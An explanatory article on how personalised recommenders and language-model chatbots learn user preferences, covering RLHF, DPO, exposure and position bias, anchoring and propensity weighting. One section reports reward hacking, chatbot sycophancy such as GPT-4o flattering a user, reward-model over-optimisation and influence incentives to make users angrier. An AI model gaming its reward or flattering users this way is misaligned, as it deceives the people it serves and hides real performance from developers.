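# Learning preferences in personalised systems: how what a system shows and asks shapes what it learns

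## How a personalised system learns preferences, and four ways its own actions distort them

A personalised system adapts what it shows or says to suit each user. Recommender systems, the older kind, pick the films, posts or products that people see on a platform. The newer kind is chatbots built on language models, which are programs trained to generate text. Both work from an estimate of what people want. Designers can't observe this directly, so they rely on preference elicitation, which is any procedure that gets people to reveal their preferences through questions, ratings, comparisons or observed behaviour. The system's policy is the rule or trained model that then decides what to show or say.

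The policy also determines what people can react to. A reader cannot click on an article the system never showed, and a chatbot's user can only judge the answers the chatbot gave. The system's outputs therefore shape the data it learns from next, a cycle known as a feedback loop.

### Kinds of preference data

Stated wishes come from surveys, settings pages and custom instructions, and people usually express them in general terms such as "accurate" or "concise". Ratings attach a number to a single item, like the stars on a film. In a comparison, a person picks one of two or more options shown together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models from such data, describes comparison scales of five or eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers often reduce each response to a win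 or loss before training.

Most platforms learn from clicks, purchases and viewing time rather than from explicit ratings, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026). This evidence takes no extra effort from users, but it is harder to interpret than ratings. People click on things they end up disliking, and the absence of a click could have many causes.

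Chatbot users can also react in words. A user who writes "shorter, please" has judged the last answer without filling in a form. *UPSHIFT* (2026) proposes a way to tailor a chatbot using such exchanges. The method assumes that when a message carries feedback, the user will on average like the next answer better than the previous one. This won't be true of every exchange, because the model may misunderstand the complaint, and many follow-ups simply move the task along.

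These sources can disagree, so what a designer learns depends a good deal on which kind of evidence they collect. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and creativity, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same request, the feature most strongly associated with ratings was length, which was not mentioned in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher. People who ranked an attribute as important gave no detectable extra weight, on average, to the text features meant to capture it, but they did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length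 less weight later.

### From preference data to a trained policy

Recommenders use past behaviour to score items for each user. Matrix factorisation, a classic method, represents each user $u$ by a list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ by a list $q_i$ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. It fits both lists to past interactions. The predicted score is the inner product $p_u^\top q_i$, which is high when large entries in the same positions of the two lists tend to have the same sign. The system then shows the items with the highest scores.

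Comparisons call for a different step, from wins and losses to scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers option $i$ to option $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that A wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

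A reward model is fitted to people's preferences to score a system's outputs, and the scores are used to train the system or select among its outputs. For chatbots, developers usually take a language model and add a small component that produces one number for each pair of request and answer. They fit it by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, in which case fitting narrows the gap between the two scores. Over many comparisons of these two answers, the gap would settle near 1 if 73 people in 100 chose A. That gap could mean that everybody leans mildly towards A or that two camps disagree firmly. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

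Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. It has three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them, then let the language model answer further requests and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard early example, used 33,000 requests for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. The last step maximises

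$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. Without such a penalty the policy can drift towards strange answers that happen to score well.

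Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy under the penalty has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that around expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the request. In a comparison both answers share the request, so the constant cancels, and the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that developers can apply to the policy itself:

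$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the one-point gap between A and B requires raising the odds of A over B about 22,000-fold relative to the starting model. The probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of words, so small changes to each word's probability can produce a change this large. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but Lambert reports that it performs slightly worse in several comparisons. One likely reason is that basic DPO learns from answers collected beforehand, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones.

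Standard RLHF also simplifies by drawing requests from a fixed collection, so an answer has no effect on what the person asks next. In actual use, an answer does affect the next request, and it may also change what the person wants. The objective above has no term for either effect.

### The feedback loop in a news app

Take Ana, who has just installed a news app that learns from taps.

1. The app has no data on Ana, so it starts from the average reader. It puts the chance that Ana taps on an article at 0.6 for politics, 0.5 for sport and 0.3 for science.
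2. It fills the home screen with the five highest-scoring articles, three on politics and two on sport. These articles and their positions are Ana's exposure.
3. Ana taps on two of the politics stories.
4. The app records two taps and three articles passed over. Science leaves no trace in the log.
5. Overnight the app refits its model. Ana's score for politics rises, and the next morning four of the five articles are about politics.

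*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the same cycle in three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the model's results back to users. It helps to distinguish the system's estimate of how relevant an item is to a user from the user's own preference for it, as the simulation model in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) does. The app stores the estimate but never observes the preference.

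A feedback loop can also correct errors. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated a recommender that began by underestimating one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round added accurate new information about what users wanted, and the error eventually disappeared. Whether a loop corrects an error depends largely on whether the new data can contradict the old estimate. Suppose that after three months Ana's log holds hundreds of taps on politics and none on science. Four different histories could have produced this log.

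### Options never shown leave no data

Ana may like science reporting as much as politics, but the app may never have shown her any science articles. Exposure bias is error in estimated preferences that arises because the system chose which options people could react to. A missing tap can mean that Ana was not interested or that the article never appeared, and methods that learn from clicks often count both as a lack of interest. This bias distorts the app's estimate of Ana's preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

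Collecting more data under the same policy does not fix this, because the policy still determines which articles reach the log. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example with two film viewers whose tastes differ. A recommender that acts on its own estimates wrongly infers that they want the same films, while one that recommends at random detects the difference. Random recommendation is a crude form of exploration, which means showing options that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Analysts can also reweight reactions by propensity, the probability that the system would show a given option to a given person, but an option with zero propensity is never shown, so there are no reactions to reweight.

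Users can also disappear from the data. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users left the platform when it recommended nothing to them, and newcomers tended to come from the larger group. The group with less initial interest in the item shrank from 504 users in 1,000 to 89.

### The question or display shapes the answer

In a second version, the app does show Ana science articles, so she could tap on them, but they always appear in the bottom slot, beneath politics stories labelled "most read". People favour items near the top of a list regardless of merit, partly because they stop looking further down and partly because they trust the ranking. The label adds social pressure. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that ratings are distributed differently once people have seen what others think. Questions can also skew what the app learns, for example if it asks new users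 only which political topics they follow.

The log now contains real reactions, but each reflects both Ana's taste and the layout. Presentation also affects reactions to chatbots. Lambert mentions that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it replies too fast, and notes that researchers have hardly studied how small interface changes affect the preferences people report.

Removing the influence of the display assumes that the person has a settled preference underneath it, and they may not. The PRISM study by Chen and colleagues draws on older psychological work which holds that people often construct a preference when they are asked for it. If Ana has never weighed science against politics, no neutral screen could reveal which she prefers, and whoever designs the screen partly decides her answer.

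### The person changes

Ana may instead have arrived with a taste for science that three months of politics replaced. Ana now follows several commentators and would choose politics from any menu. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person prefers rather than in the system's estimate of it. The app's estimate may now be right, so a check on predictive accuracy will not detect the shift. A fair trial of science articles would have exposed a mistake if the app had merely never shown them, but here it would confirm the estimate. Pagan and colleagues note more generally that data can represent the world accurately even when the system's earlier decisions shaped that world.

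There is experimental evidence that feeds can change people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of attitudes to policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. In the smaller group whose accounts the researchers could inspect, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for its existing users had no comparable effect, perhaps because people keep following the accounts it led them to. Neither switch measurably changed party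 allegiance. The study measured political attitudes rather than reading tastes, and it tested X's whole algorithm, so it does not isolate the effect of personalisation.

A Google DeepMind experiment, *Tailored to you* (2026), comes closer to doing so. For five days, 992 people sought daily advice from language models with or without personalisation. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, which happened in both conditions. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

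### Training exploits flaws in the signal

The last possibility is that the app's developers trained it to maximise taps, and that political stories lend themselves to headlines that withhold the one fact a reader wants. Ana opens the story, finds little in it and closes it ten seconds later. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward without delivering what its designers meant the reward to measure. Misleading headlines would cause some error even in a system that only recorded taps, but training on taps increases the error because the policy learns to favour them.

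A well-known form of this in chatbots is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded with admiration to a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. Lambert writes that preference data can reinforce this behaviour when they favour supportive answers over accurate ones. In a test his book describes, researchers at Anthropic split preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy on one reward model and used the other as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this over-optimisation, but Lambert considers some of it unavoidable as long as the reward is itself a learned approximation.

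A system can also exploit a flaw in the user. If angry readers tap more, a policy trained on taps over several months earns more reward by making Ana angrier. Such a system has an influence incentive, meaning that its training objective rewards it for changing people so that they give higher rewards. Language models trained directly on users' reactions can also acquire this incentive.

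## Asking people what they want without steering the answer

When Ana installed her news app, it had no data on her, a problem designers call a cold start. It therefore treated her as an average reader. The app could have asked her what she likes, but its designers' choice of questions and screen layout would have affected her answers.

### Questions about items, attributes and intended use

An item question is about a particular thing, such as which of two films the person would rather watch. An attribute question is about a property shared by many items, such as a film's genre or the number of gears on a bicycle. One attribute answer can rule out thousands of items, so the person doesn't have to go through the catalogue one by one. But attribute questions assume that the person knows the field. Kostric, Balog and Radlinski (2021), in *Soliciting User Preferences in Conversational Recommender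 Systems via Usage-related Questions*, give the example of someone who wants a bicycle for commuting but doesn't know how thick the tyres should be. They propose asking how the person will use the item instead.

Kostric and colleagues turn customer reviews into questions. A filter picks out sentences that mention a product feature and contain "for" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", such as a remark that fat tyres are perfect for conquering tough terrain. A language model then rewrites the sentence as a yes-or-no question, asking whether the customer would like a bike that is great for conquering tough terrain. Of 1,115 Amazon review sentences that passed the filter, crowd workers could turn 838 into questions. The largest model the team trained on this data identified unusable sentences with 88% accuracy. The team tested only the writing of the questions, not whether the answers lead to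 better recommendations. A question bank built this way also leaves out any use that reviewers never mention, and the system still has to work out which tyres and gears suit commuting.

Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, studied when a system should move from asking about attributes to asking about items. They showed 328 people scripted conversations with a recommender, in eight scenarios that ran from vague wishes to specific ones, and asked them to pick the reply they would want at that point. Most people picked attribute questions in the early scenarios. Item questions became steadily more popular, and in the later scenarios people picked them more often than attribute questions. Only 21% of participants thought attribute questions worked in every situation, and 25% thought item questions did.

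This makes sense because someone with no film in mind can still say "something funny", while someone who has already settled on quirky comedies will reveal more by choosing between two titles than by answering another question about genre. But the participants chose the question they would like to be asked, and the experiment did not measure which question would have helped the system learn more.

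The same team had annotators label an existing set of 999 film conversations. A language model flagged 3,437 turns where the system might need to ask something, and the annotators confirmed about 60% of them. They favoured asking about both items and attributes in 47% of the confirmed turns, items alone in 29% and attributes alone in 24%. They agreed moderately well on what kind of question to ask (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on whether a turn needed a question at all (0.24). A system trained on their majority vote would therefore learn when to ask from unreliable labels.

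Xia and colleagues trained a system with separate components for asking questions and recommending films. It placed the right film in its top ten 31% of the time, compared with 27% for the best earlier system they tried. A version without the separate components reached 34%, but was worse at identifying which of two replies people preferred.

### Topics the system never asks about

Suppose the news app covers ten topics but can ask about only three at sign-up. It asks about politics, sport and business, which have the most taps in its log, perhaps only because the app has shown them most. Suppose also that each topic is the favourite of 10% of users. Then 70% of users can't name their favourite. If the screen tells them to pick the best of the three, they will pick something else, and the app may estimate that each of the three topics is the favourite of a third of its users.

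Suppose the app instead picks its three topics at random for each new user. It still misses the favourite of 70% of them, so at first randomising improves its knowledge of its readers as a whole more than its knowledge of Ana. Every topic now gets answers from about 30% of users, so the app can discover that interest is spread across all ten. It can also guess a user's interest in the topics it didn't ask about from the answers of people who responded similarly.

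When a system chooses which questions to ask, its data lacks people's preferences on the topics it leaves out. This is selection bias in elicitation, a form of exposure bias that can begin before the first recommendation. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, wanted to measure its effect but found no public dataset of elicitation questions and answers. They simulated one using data from a Yahoo music service, where 15,400 users had rated songs they chose from a set of 1,000. The service had also collected ratings of randomly chosen songs, which served as an unbiased test.

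The dataset had no topics, so the researchers created them by clustering songs. They used a fifth of the unbiased ratings to place songs near each other when similar people had rated them, then grouped the songs into 25 to 100 clusters. They combined each user's song ratings into topic ratings and fitted matrix factorisation to the biased topic ratings, with and without inverse propensity weighting, a correction that gives more weight to the kinds of rating that were less likely to enter the data.

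The correction cut the average error in predicted topic ratings from 1.30 points to 0.83 with 25 topics, and from 1.31 to 0.85 with 100. It hardly improved how well the model ordered each user's top three topics. On a measure of this where 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.746 to 0.751 with 25 topics and from 0.746 to 0.752 with 100. A system that only has to choose which topics to put first would gain little from the correction.

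In a second simulation, Gupta and colleagues invented users and topics so that they could set the strength of the bias. When users' liking for a topic fully determined the chance of seeing their rating, the correction raised the ranking score from 0.818 to 0.836. When three quarters of the data came from random sampling, the correction lowered the score from 0.761 to 0.751, even though it made the predicted ratings more accurate. The researchers suspect that the mostly random data held too little signal about preferences. All of this evidence is indirect, because the bias in the Yahoo data came from listeners choosing what to rate, not from a system choosing what to ask.

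A system that asks users what they want can still favour popular items when it makes recommendations. In *Towards Fair Conversational Recommender Systems*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied three systems that ask users about attributes and then recommend music artists. Every artist on the shortlist matched everything the user had asked for, but one system recommended artists who were almost eight times as popular as the shortlist average. The researchers also warn of systems that ask everyone the same few questions because the answers narrow the catalogue quickly. A film's length, for example, splits the catalogue well, but many viewers don't care about it.

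### Spreading the questions out

In *Diverse User Preference Elicitation with Multi-Armed Bandits*, Parapar and Radlinski (2021) build exploration into the questions they ask users. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of the choice between using what one knows and trying something new, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In their method, each machine, or arm, is a topic such as a film genre, and each user has a separate bandit.

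1. For each topic the system keeps an estimate $\mu$ of how much the user likes it and a count $k$ of the answers so far, both starting at zero.
2. It draws a random number for each topic from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $1/(k+1)$, and picks the topic with the highest draw.
3. Within that topic, it asks about the item least like those it has already asked about.
4. It converts the user's rating to a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, replaces $\mu$ with $(\mu k + r)/(k+2)$ and adds one to $k$. If the item belongs to several topics, it updates them all.

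Say the first question is about a comedy and the user loves it, so $r=1$. The estimate for comedy rises to 0.5 and its variance falls to 0.5. An untried genre still has mean 0 and variance 1, so its draw is higher than comedy's about 34% of the time. With 20 genres in the data, the next question will probably be about something else. As answers accumulate, the variances shrink and the system returns more often to what the user likes.

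Parapar and Radlinski compared this with a greedy method, which always asks about the item it expects the user to like most. They used film ratings from 51,869 people and product ratings from 29,598, and let each method ask between 5 and 75 questions. On the usual test with the film data, the greedy method scored higher when only the top ten recommendations counted. But that test checks recommendations against a small held-out share of each person's ratings, where popular items are over-represented, so a method that asks about popular items and then recommends them scores misleadingly well. When the researchers also counted the ratings that each method had left unused, the bandit's recommendations were more accurate and more diverse at every list length they tried.

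Counting leftover items is also problematic because each method leaves different ones behind. The authors argue that easy, popular leftovers can't explain the bandit's lead, since it recommended less popular items than the greedy method did. A more serious limit is that both methods could only ask about items the person had already rated, and the study included only people with at least 100 ratings. Newcomers will often have no opinion on an obscure film, so the authors suggest asking them about well-known items within each topic first.

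### Ratings drift towards the number on the screen

Besides missing answers, systems can collect inaccurate ones, because many display a predicted rating ("we think you'd give this 4.5 stars") before asking the person for their own. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports three experiments on how seeing the prediction affects the person's rating.

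In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some first saw an invented prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. The episode's average rating was 3.48 among people who saw the high number, 2.78 among those who saw the low number, and 3.22 among those who saw no prediction. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Showing the number after the episode worked just as well, so the number probably influences people when they choose a rating, not while they watch. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, which could have been chance.

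The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. The recommender showed some predictions raised by 1.5 stars, some lowered by 1.5 and the rest unchanged. Ratings in the raised and lowered groups differed by 0.53 standard deviations. Unchanged predictions had no detectable effect compared with showing no prediction. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes with predictions shifted by various amounts, and on average each star of shift moved their ratings by 0.35 stars. The correlation between the shift and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely between people, from −0.27 to 0.87.

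This makes it hard for a designer to measure the app's accuracy. Suppose Ana would give a podcast 3 stars unprompted, but the app displays a prediction of 4. On these figures, she will give it about 3.35. The app records an error of 0.65 when the true error is 1, so it looks more accurate than it is. If it then predicted 3.35 for a very similar podcast, she would answer about 3.12, and in a few rounds the error would almost vanish. This assumes that the pull is constant and that the app completely replaces its old estimate each time. It is not known whether real systems behave this way. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a later review by the same group, lists how persistent the effect is and how it develops over repeated rounds as open questions.

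The review also covers experiments in which participants heard samples of songs and said how much they would pay for them. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised the amount by almost 20%. Average ratings from other users have about as strong an effect as personal predictions, and showing both together has no additional effect.

### Whether there was an answer before the question

These results may mean that people had no exact preference to report and constructed one when asked, as the psychologist Paul Slovic has argued people often do. If so, general and specific questions can bring different things to mind. If the app asks Ana whether she cares about science, she may think of the reader she hopes to be. When she sees a headline about fungi at seven in the morning, she may think about whether she wants to read that article right then.

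The anchoring experiments support this view up to a point. The participants rated an episode they had just finished, so poor memory doesn't explain the shift in their ratings. They weren't simply copying a number from one scale to another either, because the effect carried over from stars to cents. But the results are also compatible with a settled preference. A viewer may know that the episode was fairly good without knowing whether that means 3 stars or 3.5, and use the displayed prediction to choose. A viewer who trusts the system may also treat its prediction as evidence, which would explain why the supposed test version had less influence. The experiments show that a displayed prediction changes the ratings people give, but they are much weaker evidence that it changes how much people like the episode.

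Many preferences look stable. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues had people rate films a second time. With no prediction on display, the new ratings largely matched the old ones. They drifted only when the researchers displayed a prediction deliberately set one star above or below the person's original rating. In the PRISM study of chatbots, Chen and colleagues found lasting differences between people in how much they reward length, and randomising the order of the survey items shifted stated importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100. At least some preferences about films and answer length therefore seem to exist before anyone asks about them. The idea that a preference forms only when someone asks is more plausible for topics the person has never thought about, and new users meet many of these.

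### What people say matters and what they reward

Even a stable and honest answer may not help the designer decide what to do. In the PRISM survey, people scored the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average, and helpfulness at 90. Almost everyone wants these things, so the question barely distinguishes one user from another. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at how each person ranked the seven attributes against each other, and asked whether people who ranked an attribute higher also rewarded it more in their ratings.

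The average link between stated priorities and ratings was 0.85 rating points when the researchers measured an attribute by other participants' impressions of the model, and zero when they used simple text features. A blend of twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's impressions, gave 0.33. Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation in both the attribute and the stated priority. The link with impressions disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so people were not merely favouring models that everyone liked.

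The gap between people's words and behaviour doesn't necessarily mean they don't know what they want. The text feature meant to capture factuality only counted numbers and capitalised words, and it had almost no relation to whether people found an answer factual. Longer answers did strike people as more factual, so a person who asks for facts and then rewards length may be consistent by their own standards. They may also be mistaken about which answer has the better facts, but the study can't show whether they are, since nobody checked the answers independently.

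Concrete remarks were more useful. Automatic rules found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, though the rules missed most indirect requests. Relative priorities added no detectable information about a person's preferred answer length beyond what these remarks provided.

Stated priorities and concrete remarks did little to help predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model fitted to everyone's ratings got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable gain, adding concrete remarks raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and using a better model of the average user raised it by 1.11. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, with models from late 2023, so longer histories might do better, but six conversations is already more than a system usually has for a new user.

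### What to ask, what to hide, when to ask again

A designer who needs to set the length of replies should ask about length. Chen and colleagues recommend asking directly about such visible properties and checking the responses against the person's later choices. Broad questions about values or quality are a better guide to which model a person will like than to how it should format a reply. Every topic needs some chance of coming up, and an open box for "something else" is easy to add. A skip button also helps, because a person with no view on film length will otherwise make one up, and the app will store it as a fact.

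In the sitcom experiment, a predicted rating shifted people's own ratings just as much when they saw it before the episode as when they saw it while rating, so hiding it on the rating screen is not enough. According to the 2022 review by Adomavicius and colleagues, none of seven display designs removed this effect, although it was weaker with graphical displays than with numbers. A list of recommended items without ratings produced no discernible bias. That looks like the safest default, but users who find the numbers helpful in choosing would lose them. A platform that keeps the numbers should at least log what it displayed. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes using an algorithm to adjust distorted ratings afterwards, which seems hard to do well without such a record.

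Preferences also change over time. Parapar and Radlinski suggest asking again to check a preference the system has only inferred from behaviour, and to revisit old answers, starting with the oldest. Preferences can also depend on context. In PRISM, people favoured longer responses more strongly in conversations about controversial subjects, so one setting for all conversations will be wrong some of the time. When the app asks Ana again, it should probably give her a blank scale. If it fills in its current estimate for her to confirm, the estimate may sway her answer, as in the experiment by Cosley and colleagues, and her agreement will be weaker evidence of what she wants.

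## Estimating preferences from choices the system arranged

Once Ana has answered the sign-up questions, most of what the news app learns about her comes from her reactions to the stories it picks. Suppose she likes 60% of the stories she sees on politics (topic A) and 70% of those on science (topic B), and that these rates never change. Real tastes can change, but keeping Ana's fixed makes it easier to see how much error comes from the app's choices.

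The app initially estimates that Ana prefers politics. Of the next 100 stories, 90 are about politics and 10 about science, and on average she likes 54 of the politics stories (60%) and 7 of the science stories (70%). An app that ranks topics by total likes will put politics ahead by almost eight to one. It will then show politics even more often, which widens the gap.

### Dividing likes by propensities

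The propensities here are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Dividing each count by its propensity gives 54/0.9 = 60 likes for A and 7/0.1 = 70 for B. These are how many likes Ana would give on average if the app showed her 100 stories on each topic. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, divides each like by the probability that the app would show that story.

To see why this works in general, number the slots in the feed from 1 to $n$. Let $a_t$ be 1 if slot $t$ holds a story on B and 0 otherwise, let $p_t$ be the probability with which the app puts B there, and let $r_t$ be 1 if Ana likes the story and 0 if she doesn't. The estimate of her liking for B is

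$$\hat\theta_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{a_t\, r_t}{p_t}.$$

B appears in slot $t$ with probability $p_t$, and Ana then likes it with probability $\theta_B$. Each term therefore averages $p_t\theta_B/p_t = \theta_B$, however much the app favours the topic.

Here the app could divide Ana's 7 likes by the 10 science stories it showed. That stops working when the propensity varies with something that also affects her reaction. Suppose half of the 100 slots are in the morning, when Ana likes 50% of science stories, and half are in the evening, when she likes 90%. The app shows her one science story in the morning and nine in the evening. She likes 8.6 of the ten on average, so simple division gives 86%, but her true average across all slots is 70%. Dividing the average likes in each period by that period's propensity, 1/50 in the morning and 9/50 in the evening, gives 0.5/0.02 + 8.1/0.18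 = 70 likes per 100 slots. The same error arises across users when an app shows science mainly to people it already expects to like it.

Sometimes nobody recorded what people saw, so their choices can't be divided by the number of showings. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a machine-learning researcher who has a 90% chance of coming across a paper in the same field and a 60% chance of coming across one in physics. The researcher cites 80% of the papers they see in either field. They will therefore cite 72% of the machine-learning papers and 48% of the physics papers, and a system trained on citations will rate physics as less relevant. Dividing each citation rate by the chance of seeing the paper, 0.9 or 0.6, gives 80% for both fields.

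### Small, wrong and missing propensities

The propensities cancel only if the app recorded the ones it actually used and none of them is zero, because a topic that is never shown produces no choices to reweight.

Small propensities also make the estimate noisy. The variance of a single term in the sum is $\theta/p - \theta^2$, which is 0.31 for A and 6.51 for B. If the app fills each slot at random with these probabilities, the standard deviation over 100 slots is about 6 points for A and 26 for B. One extra like for a science story moves B's estimate by ten points, while one for a politics story moves A's by about one. Dividing by the actual number of science stories gives a steadier estimate, but Ana will still like five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, which would put B behind A. Designers often cap the weights to reduce the noise, but a cap of 5 would cut B's estimate from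 70 to 35, wrongly ranking it below A again.

Gupta, Wang and colleagues also describe a correction that avoids large weights. It estimates the chance that Ana would have liked a story when no like was recorded. Of the 100 slots, 93 contain no like for B. If the app starts with a guess that Ana likes 70% of science stories, the chance that she would have liked one in such a slot is $0.7 \times 0.9/(1-0.07)$, or about 68%. That adds 63 hidden likes to the 7 recorded ones and gives 70 again. The estimate varies less than even the uncorrected count. But it depends on a starting guess at the same rate the app is trying to estimate, and a guess of 50% would give 51.

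Underestimating a propensity does more harm than overestimating it. Under some simplifying assumptions, the same paper shows that weighting has less bias than no correction if every estimated propensity is below 1 and above $\pi/(2-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the true value. For B that lower limit is about 0.053. An app that estimates B's propensity at 0.05 credits B with 140 likes out of 100, which is further from the truth than the raw 7. An estimate of 0.2 gives 35, which is closer to the truth but still ranks B below A.

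When a log has no propensities, analysts often guess them from how many interactions each item received. With Ana's data alone, this would be useless because A and B would get the same score. B has 7 of her 61 likes, so its guessed propensity is 7/61, and dividing 7 by 7/61 gives 61. The same calculation gives 61 for A. In practice, analysts count interactions across all users. This preserves the differences between individuals, but it treats an item that people actually like as one that the system showed too often.

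Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DPR*, add that such counts don't account for how exposure builds up over rounds. In their model, an item's share of exposure in each round is proportional to its previous share multiplied by the rate at which people like it. If items A and B started with equal exposure and like rates of 60% and 70%, B would have almost five times A's exposure after ten rounds. A single count at the end can't separate the modest difference in taste from the effect of compounding exposure.

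### Whether the person looked

So far we have assumed that Ana looks at every story the app shows her. That is roughly true of short-video apps, where each recommendation fills the screen and starts playing by itself. On a news app's home screen, though, she may never reach the bottom slot. The resulting error in estimating her preferences is called position bias.

If all ten science stories sit in the bottom slot and Ana looks there half the time, she will like 3.5 of them on average. The chance that a given slot holds a science story and Ana looks at it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and 3.5/0.05 is again 70. The app set the 0.1 itself, but it has to estimate the 0.5. One way is to shuffle the stories on a small share of visits and compare how often people tap the same story in different slots.

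This recovers the likes that go missing when people don't look, but it doesn't remove the extra taps that stories at the top get because people trust their position. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, position bias makes positive reactions unreliable, and models of users' trust are among the remedies. In a ratings study covered by the survey, people mostly rated items they liked, and otherwise ones they found especially good or bad. Because those users chose what to rate, the system has no record of the propensities.

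### Modelling the choice from a set

Another approach leaves the propensities out and models each tap as a choice from the options on the screen. Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops*, call their version the Dirichlet-Luce model. Each option $k$ has a weight $\theta_k$, the weights add up to one, and the probability that a person picks $k$ from a displayed set $C$ is

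$$P(k \mid C) = \frac{\theta_k}{\sum_{j\in C}\theta_j}.$$

With two options on the screen this is the Bradley-Terry model, with $\theta$ in place of $e^r$.

Suppose the app shows Ana two stories at a time and she taps one. Her weights for A, B and a third topic C, sport, are in the ratio 6 to 7 to 3. The app pairs A with C on 90 screens and A with B on 10. She will pick A about 65 times, C 30 times and B 5 times, so B has the lowest count even though it is her favourite. The model estimates her weights from how often she picks each topic over the one shown with it. She picks A over C by two to one and B over A by about seven to six, which gives back the original ratio.

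To fit the weights, the model multiplies the probabilities of all the choices:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\prod_k \theta_k^{\,y_k}}{\prod_C \left(\sum_{j\in C}\theta_j\right)^{\mu(C)}},$$

where $y_k$ is how often the person chose option $k$ and $\mu(C)$ is how often the app displayed the set $C$. A model that ignores exposure treats every choice as one from the whole catalogue. The weights of the whole catalogue add up to one, so the denominator disappears, and with it all information about what was on the screen.

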